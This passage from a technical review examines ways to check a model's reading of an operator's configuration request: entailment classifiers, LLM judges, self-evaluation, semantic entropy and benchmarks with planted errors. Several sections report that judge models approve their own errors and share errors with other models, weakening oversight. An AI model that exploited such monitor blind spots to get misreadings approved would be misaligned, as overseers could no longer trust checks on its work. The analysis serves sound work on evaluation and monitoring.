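A developer can get around this by adding the company's defaults to the premise. If the premise includes the request and the rule "Services restart after a crash unless the operator says otherwise", the restart setting follows from it. The EU region would follow too if company policy required it. But somebody has to list the defaults and keep the list up to date, and a longer premise can be cut off before the model reads all of it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of lightweight detectors, describes summaries that an inference model wrongly passed. Each contained a single altered fact, and the passage needed to refute it came after the point where the source text was cut off.

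### One requirement at a time

The developer can also split both texts into single requirements. Testing each requirement in the reading against the request and the defaults finds inventions, and testing each requirement in the request against the reading finds omissions. A wrong value usually fails at least one of these tests. The billing request and the reading with the added region need seven tests, three for the requirements in the request and four for those in the reading.

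The main gain is that each flag points to a particular requirement. The developer can treat omissions and inventions differently, for example by blocking a configuration that lacks a CPU limit but asking the operator about an added region. Smaller units may also make individual errors easier to find. On summaries, *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* got its best results by testing sentence by sentence, which took about 20 times as much computation as one test. It suggests splitting texts into separate claims as a next step. It also found that the inference model wrongly flagged very short answers, such as "two". Each requirement should therefore be a full sentence, such as "The billing service has at least 50 GB of storage".

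This kind of test requires a model to find the relevant requirement among several. Doan and colleagues gave models three short statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim that matched one of them. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, was right 98.9% of the time, and the smaller Phi-4 Mini was right 89.4% of the time. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant statement rarely changed their answers.

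However, these were two of the best of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested. Four of the seven scored below 60% when the claim matched nothing in the premise and the right answer was "cannot be determined". An invented requirement puts a model in this position, since the request does not mention a region. The sentences in the experiment were also much simpler than most requests.

Splitting can introduce errors too. "On weekdays, keep CPU use below 40%" loses its meaning if the limit and the weekdays end up in separate requirements. If a language model does the splitting and leaves the CPU limit off its list, none of the tests will cover it. Giving the same list to a judge instead of an inference model would leave the same gap.

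### Numbers and negation

The reasoning about direction depends on the classifier treating 60 as greater than 50. Ravichander and colleagues tested nine published inference models on five sets of problems with quantities. One problem was whether "employs less than 700 men" follows from "employs 100 men". On average, the models did no better than a program that always gives the most common label. A simple program that extracted the numbers and compared them by rule beat the best model by 24.2% on numerical reasoning, but did 8.1% worse where the problem depended more on language. The models date from 2019 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The result still favours comparing numbers by rule, which is easy when a configuration has labelled fields.

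Entailment tests can have trouble with vague quantities when the vague word is in the premise. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) examined an inference model based on RoBERTa, a widely used encoder. When the premise gave an exact percentage, the model's judgements were sensible: it accepted "most" for values from 60% to 100% and "few" for values up to 20%. When the premise contained the vague word and the hypothesis the percentage, it tended to label the pair "neutral". If a translator turns "send most of the traffic through the edge" into a setting of 70%, a test that uses the request as the premise would therefore tend to flag a reasonable reading.

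*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports RoBERTa-large's accuracy on standard inference datasets and on pairs to which other researchers had added "not". Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 56.0% on SNLI and from 90.6% to 69.9% on MNLI, but did not fall on RTE. The model did well on the negated sentences already in SNLI and MNLI, but these are few, and removing the negation often leaves the right label unchanged. Extra training on negation raised the SNLI figure from 56.0% to 56.5% at best. Some newer language models have no such trouble with simple sentences. Qwen3-8B was almost always right when Doan and colleagues negated the premise, the claim or both.

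Access policies consist largely of rules about what is required or allowed, and such rules are harder to reason about, even for language models. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested inferences such as "It is obligatory to answer, so it is permitted to answer" and the logically related "It is not permitted to answer, so it is not obligatory". Even the best models were often inconsistent on such basic inferences.

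Entailment is still a better test than similarity for small changes of meaning. Chen and Eger tested whether automatic metrics scored a paraphrase of a sentence higher than a near-copy with a planted error, such as a wrong number, a negation, a dropped word or an addition. On translations, metrics built from inference models did roughly 30% to 50% better than the best standard metric that wasn't trained on human scores. Frias's similarity gate failed on rewrites of the same kind.

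### Inference models against language models

An inference model is much smaller than a large language model and needs less computing power to run. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on a dataset called HalluciGen. Each example has a source sentence, a good paraphrase or translation, and a bad one with an error such as a changed number, a negation or an addition. People wrote many of the errors. The detector has to pick the bad version. The test set had 119 examples each for English and Swedish paraphrases, and 100 for each direction of translation.

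The table reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. It compares one multilingual inference model with the best language model for each task. Gogoulou and colleagues tried six prompts, so the table gives both the average over prompts and the best single result.

| Task | Inference model | Best language model, average | Best language model, best prompt |
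|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Swedish paraphrase | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| French to English | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| German to English | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The inference model did better than the language models on Swedish paraphrases and French-to-English translation, whatever the prompt. On the other tasks, a language model with a well-chosen prompt did better. Some of the language models' errors were unusable answers, such as that both versions were wrong. The inference model could not give such an answer, because the researchers compared its entailment scores for the two versions. The language models, from the Llama 3, Mixtral, EuroLLM and GPT-SW3 families, are well behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a language model can do now.

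HalluciGen is also easier than checking a request in two ways. First, the detector only has to pick out the one version that is wrong, whereas a live system has a single reading that may be right. Second, Gogoulou and colleagues count a version as wrong only if the source does not entail it. For the source "it is cold and wet", they count "it is cold and windy" as an error but not "it is cold". A reading that drops the CPU limit would also pass, so the scores don't measure whether a detector catches omissions.

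### From general text to a specialised domain

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) tested how well an entailment detector transfers to a new field. They trained DeBERTa, another encoder, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, and tested it on 4,500 others. They then trained classifiers on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims that research abstracts either support or contradict. One of these classifiers was PubMedBERT, an encoder originally trained on medical research.

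| Encoder | Training for the task | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | general inference data | HaluEval | 0.650 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.977 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | SciFact | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | SciFact | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | SciFact | 0.808 |

The detector that scored 0.977 was trained on the same kind of errors as those in the benchmark. An ordinary inference model scored only 0.650 on the same test. On scientific claims, the detector trained on HaluEval performed close to chance. It labelled nearly all of the claims as hallucinated, and its accuracy was 35%.

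Part of the high score on HaluEval may not come from entailment. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text and left just the question and answer, F1 on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector could apparently spot wrong answers without the source. On summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so there it did use the source. A detector can't spot a misread request this way, because "at least 60 GB" is as plausible as "at least 50 GB" until someone compares it with the request.

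PubMedBERT's score of 0.808 shows that training on text from the right field can help a great deal, even with only 484 labelled examples. But the test set had just 106 claims, so the margin of error is nearly 0.1 either way, and the gap between 0.582 and 0.610 could easily be due to chance.

To get the same improvement for network requests, a developer would need an encoder trained on networking text and a set of labelled misreadings. Chundru and Biswas's DeBERTa model failed completely when trained on 2,100 HaluEval examples and needed about 5,300 to reach an F1 of 0.70. Islam and Calheiros's whole collection has only 716 requests.

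## Why a model can approve its own misreading

A developer without enough labelled examples to train an entailment classifier can have a general language model check the readings instead. There are three ways to do this, each based on a different assumption about errors.

In self-evaluation, the model that produced the reading also grades it. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, run the grading in a fresh conversation. This method assumes that a model can catch a mistake when grading that it made when translating. In sampled agreement, the model translates the request several times, on the assumption that correct readings recur while wrong ones vary. A developer can also use a different model as the judge, which assumes that the two models misread different requests. All three checks fail when every attempt to read a request leads to the same mistake.

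### What shared errors cost

Suppose a model misreads 100 out of 1,000 requests. A judge approves every correct reading, and it approves a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake as the translator. These invented figures show how the result depends on the share of mistakes that the judge repeats:

| Share of the translator's errors that the judge repeats | Misread and caught | Misread and approved | Share of approved readings that are wrong |
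|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 6.25% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |

So 1% of all requests are misread and approved if the judge repeats a tenth of the errors, and 6% if it repeats 60%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. They study two models that judge the same claims, and call it false agreement when both accept a false one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

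p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula also applies to a translator and a judge, assuming that when both misread a request, they misread it in the same way. If each misreads 10% of requests and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both misread 1% of requests. The 6% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open-weight models on five datasets of true and false claims. It averaged 0.25 for the models' text answers, which would put the invented example at about 3%. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly.

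The formula shows why using a judge from a different model family helps so little. In the invented example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces approved misreadings from 4.2% to 3.3% of requests, while halving the judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces them to 2.9%. Choosing a more accurate judge may therefore help more than choosing one made by another company.

Some shared errors can be detected without a reference answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. In the rest, at least one of the models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as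 a correct verdict. A judge that consistently misreads "below 40%" as "above 40%" would also pass the test.

### How often models share errors

The largest studies use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

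This 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the 60% in the invented example. If a judge is wrong on half of the translator's errors and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the errors.

Models' errors can overlap more in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

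Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, and so do models that are more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Their measure of similarity is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree.

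Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

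A panel of judges only helps to the extent that its members make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 sentence pairs and asked for an entailment verdict on each. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges can raise it above 2.6.

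The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, so some of these errors are disagreements with a narrow majority of people rather than clear mistakes.

Adding judges can make approval of a misreading more likely, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). If each judge has a 60% chance of approving a particular wrong reading, a majority of nine judges will approve it 73% of the time, even if they vote independently.

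*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap in errors when models checked outputs against lists of criteria. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Models typically erred by accepting an output that met a criterion only in part, or by imposing conditions that the criterion did not contain. The first fault would cause a judge to miss omissions, and the second would cause it to flag correct readings as wrong.

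These figures compare judges with one another, not with the model that wrote the output. Still, checking an output against criteria resembles checking an interpretation of a request more closely than answering exam questions does, and the models are newer than those in the multiple-choice studies. A second judge may therefore add more than those studies suggest.

### Grading one's own mistakes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When the models graded their own answers, they approved 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

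A lenient judge would approve many wrong answers whoever wrote them, so Jin and colleagues had each of six models grade wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every judge was still more likely to approve its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. A judge that approved half of another model's errors would therefore approve about 70% to 90% of its own.

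Models probably approve their own misreadings largely because they repeat the same mistake. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of the cases they had first got wrong. Hiding the first reading from the judge is therefore not enough to make its verdict independent.

The problem matters more if a system uses the verdict to decide whether to try again. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the models approved them. The models corrected at most 5.9%.

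In the same study, five models approved wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, which suggests that specialised material makes self-evaluation less reliable. Larger models may do better, and reading a scan is a different skill from reading a request.

### When checking is easier than translating

Self-evaluation can still work if checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Solving an equation may take several steps, but checking a solution only requires substituting it back in. Similarly, to translate the billing request, a model has to find every requirement and put each in the right field, but it can check the result one field at a time, for example by determining whether the request makes 40% a maximum or a minimum.

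Jin and colleagues based a fix on this idea. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh run of the model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the result determines which one is kept. With this method, the share of wrong answers approved was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative that also hid the first answer. The method needs the second answer to differ from the first, so it can miss a mistake that the model repeats.

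Reasoning before the verdict also helps. In Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, a model paraphrased 26,803 factual sentences, then wrote a false version of each by changing one keyword, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland". The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Detection rate without reasoning | Detection rate with reasoning |
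|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Along with the improvement, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarm rate rose from about 4% to about 11%, as implied by the share of correct flags that Kadotani and colleagues report.

With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also detected errors better when the subject's Wikipedia page had more views. Kadotani and colleagues conclude that a model can detect errors by reasoning if it has enough relevant knowledge.

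The model wrote these errors on instruction, so they were its own only in a loose sense. When the researchers hid the planted keyword and had the model fill the gap, it chose that word only 3.17% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that a model makes consistently.

Only some checks on a request require outside knowledge. The judge can see the words "below 40%", so it needs no outside facts to check them. To check a command for a particular network switch, it must know what the command does, and few people write about such commands online. This experiment also used older models, so it gives little evidence of how much current ones know.

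### Sampled agreement and semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement in the same way as the uncertainty score U, but groups readings by meaning instead of exact wording. Suppose a model produces five differently worded readings of the billing request, three that include the CPU limit and two that omit it. If they are grouped by exact wording, each reading forms its own group and the score is 1, the maximum. Grouping by meaning produces two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and lowers the score to 0.42.

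If a model misreads a request in the same way 95% of the time, all five samples will contain that misreading in 77% of runs (0.95⁵), and the entropy will be zero. If it reads another request correctly 80% of the time, all five samples will be correct in only 33% of runs (0.8⁵). The misread request will therefore usually look safer than the one the model tends to read correctly.

Checking whether sampled answers agree worked well in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments because many wrong answers change from one sample to the next. They put 1,000 questions from each of six datasets to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and drew 15 extra answers per question. Measures of agreement generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than judges did. On arithmetic word problems answered by Gemini, a score based on semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88, while the better of two judges reached 0.51.

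The judges were limited, however, by a prompt that allowed only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure" as a reply, so they could not reason before answering. Using a different model as the judge did not consistently help. On Gemini's answers, self-evaluation had the higher F1 on three datasets and the external judge had the higher F1 on the other three.

### Confident errors and uncertain ones

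Many detectors look for signs that a model is uncertain, but a model often misreads a request without showing any. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) takes this difference into account in re-evaluating 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. It tests them on factual questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

To classify an error, they asked the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did but the model sometimes said it was unsure, they counted it as expressed uncertainty. If the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. The classification changes if one of the instructions invites the model to say "I don't know", so they classified errors both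 with and without that instruction.

These are the averages for the seven detectors that rely on estimates of uncertainty:

| Type of wrong answer | Risk score, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Risk score, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |

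The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model would express uncertainty. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", they missed half of the confabulations that remained. Kim, Gal and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty.

The figures support the more modest conclusion that the detectors respond more strongly to expressed uncertainty but also flag many confident errors. Results varied so much among the seven detectors that the averages may not describe any one of them. The table covers only wrong answers, so it gives no false alarm rates.

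The distinction is still useful for requests. A configuration usually has no field for expressing doubt, so a misreading looks like a confident answer. Rewording the request several times may reveal a misreading that depends on the phrasing. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for stable classifications. If the model misreads every paraphrase in the same way, neither rewording nor sampling will reveal the error. The uncertainty-based detectors that did best on confabulations use the model's internal states, which companies often don't make available to users.

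Cherif's HalluScan benchmark, the source of the below-chance scores mentioned earlier, compares six checks on the same 600 answers to general-knowledge and science questions. The answers came from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

| Check | AUROC over all answers |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 |
| Sampled agreement on individual claims | 0.638 |
| Entailment test | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (scores reversed) | 0.527 |
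| Separate judge (scores reversed) | 0.510 |
| Retrieval of outside evidence (scores reversed) | 0.454 |

Cherif reversed three of the scores because they tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. An operator of a live system would need labelled examples to know which scores to reverse. Cherif explains the semantic entropy result by saying that the small models repeated common misconceptions consistently but phrased correct answers in more varied ways, which would make agreement between answers a sign of error.

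Self-evaluation's first-place ranking is weak evidence that models can grade themselves. Cherif defines self-evaluation as a model rating each of its own claims from 1 to 10, but elsewhere attributes the method's performance to comparing several sampled answers. The ranking also depends on the averaging method. When every combination of model and dataset counts equally, sampled agreement comes first with 0.686 and self-evaluation second with 0.627. None of the questions asked a model to turn a request into a configuration, so a developer can't use the scores to choose a check for that task.

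### When the request leaves the meaning open

A check can also fail without making any error of its own. The billing request doesn't say whether CPU use must stay below 40% at every moment or only on average. If 70% of the operators who write these words mean the average and 30% mean every moment, a translator that always chooses the average will be wrong for 30% of them.

The check receives the same request and the same reading for both groups of operators, so it must give both the same verdict. Approving the reading is wrong for 30% of operators, and flagging it is wrong for 70%. Flagging at random doesn't help, because if the check flags the reading with probability f, its detection rate and false alarm rate on this request are both f, and its AUROC is 0.5.

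This limitation applies to embeddings, entailment tests and judges, however capable the model. It does not apply to a reading that drops the CPU limit altogether, because the omission can be seen from the request.

Checking whether sampled answers agree can sometimes reveal that a request is ambiguous. If a model produces two readings about as often as operators mean them, the entropy will be high. High entropy is a reason to ask the operator, but it doesn't identify the right reading. If the model always chooses the likelier meaning, the entropy will be zero even though the request is ambiguous.

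Context can reduce the error by separating operators who use the same words differently. Suppose 1,000 operators work in two teams:

| | Mean the average | Mean every moment |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 600 | 50 |
| Team B | 100 | 250 |

A check that is given the operator's team can approve the average for Team A and flag it for Team B. It is then wrong for 50 operators in Team A and 100 in Team B, an error rate of 15% instead of 30%.

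Asking a question can work even better, if the operator understands it. Correcting all 300 misreadings would take 1,000 questions, one for everyone, but asking only Team B would correct 250 of them with 350 questions.

Looking up the system's state can supply a missing fact, such as which node has the lowest memory use. It can also show that an ambiguity makes no practical difference. If the billing service never uses more than 20% of the CPU, it meets the limit under either reading. If its use averages 35% but peaks at 60%, the readings call for different actions, and the model has to ask the operator which limit to enforce.

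## Experiments with planted and generated errors

To measure how many misreadings a check catches, researchers need readings that they already know to be right or wrong. One way to get them is to put errors into correct readings.

### What planted errors can show

A researcher who deletes the CPU limit from a correct configuration for the billing request knows that the result is wrong and why. The researcher can also plant 100 omissions, 100 inventions and 100 wrong values to compare detection rates for the three kinds, even if one of them is rare in practice. Planted errors do not show how often a model makes each kind of mistake, and they may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

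Many studies of factual errors use a benchmark in which a language model wrote the errors. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 10,000 questions, each with background text and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. The wrong answer could contradict the background text, reflect a misunderstanding of the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the text did not support. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, then picked the more plausible one for the benchmark.

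The errors in HaluEval closest to misread requests are answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. They make up 2,280 of the 10,000 wrong answers, but about half (1,559 of 3,109) of those that ChatGPT failed to recognise when it acted as a judge. Misunderstandings may therefore be harder for a judge to spot than other errors. However, these counts could belong to contradictions instead, because Li and colleagues list the four methods in a different order in their text than in their instructions to ChatGPT.

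*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects errors that models made without being told to. Six models wrote 17,790 answers, summaries and business descriptions from source material, and two annotators independently marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. Such labels are less certain than those of planted errors. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a text contained an error, and 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong.

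Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions in RAGTruth. The models did worst when they turned structured data about restaurants and bars into prose, with errors in 68.6% of the descriptions. Some models took an empty field to mean "no". A model that turns an operator's written request into a configuration can make the same mistake by treating something the operator left out as a requirement. RAGTruth has no category for omissions, so it cannot show whether a check would detect a missing CPU limit.

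### Thresholds that catch 95% of errors

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) used both benchmarks to test whether embeddings and entailment can reveal that an answer is unfaithful to its source documents. The main detector averages three scores, each of which rises when an answer looks unsupported. The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any document. For the entailment score, a classifier estimates how likely the documents are to entail each sentence of the answer, and the least supported sentence determines the score. The third score is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

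Sinha sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a chosen detection rate on average, as long as new errors resemble the labelled ones. It does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With 595 labelled wrong answers and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 30th-lowest of their scores, so about 5% of wrong answers fall below it.

| Wrong answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
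|---|---|---|
| Swapped between questions on similar topics | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio (biographies written by GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers were easy to detect because they scored 0.49 on average and correct answers 0.11, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. The false alarm rate on HaluEval was still 90% when the target was lowered to 80%, and each of the three scores alone did almost as badly as the combination.

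Sinha also tried stronger methods on HaluEval. A large encoder from OpenAI flagged every correct answer as an error. Two entailment models combined detected 93% of the errors but also flagged 57% of the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, detected fewer errors (67%) but flagged only 7% of the correct answers.

Sinha calls the failure of embeddings a "semantic illusion", in which a wrong answer can stay close in meaning to its source while containing an error that the embedding doesn't capture. On Sinha's account, embeddings detect synthetic errors but not real ones, and a model that reasons about the facts can detect both.

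### Does the semantic illusion hold up?

Sinha contrasts synthetic errors with real ones from HaluEval, but ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval errors on instruction and chose the most plausible ones. The gap between 0% and 100% therefore shows that crude planted errors are easier to detect than subtle ones.

RAGTruth is better evidence about errors that models make on their own. The false alarm rate of 87.7% comes from only 65 correct answers, but even the lower end of its margin of error is 77%. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves at most about 19 correct ones for calculating a false alarm rate.

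The judge's result is hard to compare with the others because it caught fewer errors. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still have a false alarm rate of about 78% if they caught only 67% of errors, so the judge was clearly better at that detection rate. However, the judge answered only "faithful" or "hallucination", so a developer can't lower a threshold to catch more errors. To catch 95% of them, the developer could flag a random 85% of the answers the judge approved, but the false alarm rate would then be 86%. The two entailment models did much better. A judge that gave a score instead of a yes or no might do better still, but the experiment didn't include one.

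Sinha also says that the scores on WikiBio run in the opposite direction from those on HaluEval, but in the reported averages wrong answers scored higher than correct ones on both (0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio, and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval).

Sinha argues from the supposed reversal that older models invent facts crudely while newer ones make plausible errors, and so embeddings will detect fewer errors as models improve. In a reading of 30 examples from each dataset, 73% of the errors in WikiBio were invented biographical facts and 87% of those in HaluEval were subtle rewordings or inferences, which gives some support for the difference. But HaluEval's errors are plausible because ChatGPT was instructed to make them so. On RAGTruth, the false alarm rate was about the same for answers from OpenAI's models (89%), Mistral (88%) and Llama 2 (86%).

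The main limitation for checking requests is that none of the three scores uses the question, and neither does the judge's prompt. All of them would rate an answer as faithful if it repeated the source accurately, even if it misunderstood the question. The experiment shows how well these methods compare an answer with a document, and the false alarm rates could be quite different when they compare an interpretation with a request.

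### Clues left by the way a benchmark was made

The same HaluEval errors were easy to detect in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), which compared each answer with the question instead of the source document. Cosine similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.94. The two results can both be true because they come from different pairs of texts, and neither shows how well embeddings detect errors in general.

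Wrong answers in HaluEval may stand out for reasons unrelated to being wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including on HaluEval, and that checking length alone can detect them as well as more sophisticated methods. Li and colleagues allowed ChatGPT's wrong answers to be about five words longer than the right ones, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative". Length, or a similar clue, may also explain why Chundru and Biswas's classifier did not need the source text on HaluEval's questions.

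Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how well a detector works without such clues. They trained a classifier on a language model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. They also report 0.98 for a simple measure of word overlap, but this result is less useful than the drop to 0.62 because the measure compares wrong answers with the reference answers, which a live system doesn't have.

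Most of the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on RAGTruth performed close to chance. In the text, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table lists one at 0.78. The errors in RAGTruth can be detected, however. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their human labels, and it performed about as well as methods that prompt GPT-4.

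To get wrong answers without a model's habits in them, Marín had a person who was not an expert answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects such as programming, finance and medicine. The wrong answers were within 20% of the length of the correct ones. Marín then measured how often an encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover four encoders:

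| Who wrote the wrong answers | Correct answer closer to the question |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on instruction (HaluEval) | 88–97% |
| A non-expert, from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on instruction | 73–76% |

Marín concludes that detectors do well on HaluEval because text written on instruction to be false carries traces of that instruction. The Claude results count against this explanation, because Claude was also instructed to write false answers and its errors were about as hard to detect as the person's errors on the same 212 questions. The high scores on HaluEval more likely come from something particular to that benchmark, such as the length or format of its answers. If so, a developer could still use a language model to plant misreadings, provided that the wrong configurations match the correct ones in format and length.

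Style can also be a clue in a benchmark with no machine-written errors. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each paired with a true answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. On these pairs, Marín found an AUROC of 0.37 for cosine similarity and 0.31 for an entailment classifier, so both tended to score the false answer higher. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.73, so the embeddings seem to contain some information about truth.

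Marín attributes the 0.73 to writing style instead, because the true answers are longer and more hedged while the false ones are short and blunt. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a test with matched styles. A classifier that had learned to recognise cautious wording would be no use on configurations, since a correct CPU limit is not worded more cautiously than a wrong one.

### Detectors that work in one domain only

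Planted errors let researchers vary one thing at a time. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) uses answers built from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 20 x 30?' is 600." It plants errors by changing the number, adding a word such as "maybe", answering a different question, giving several conflicting answers, or cutting the sentence off before the number.

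They ran the answers through Llama 3.1 8B and calculated three measures from its internal states. The hidden score and matrix entropy both describe how spread out the vectors for the answer's words are, and the attention score describes how much weight each word gives to itself. These are the AUROC values for the largest numerical errors:

| Measure | Multiplication | Historical dates | Counting words | All three mixed |
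|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

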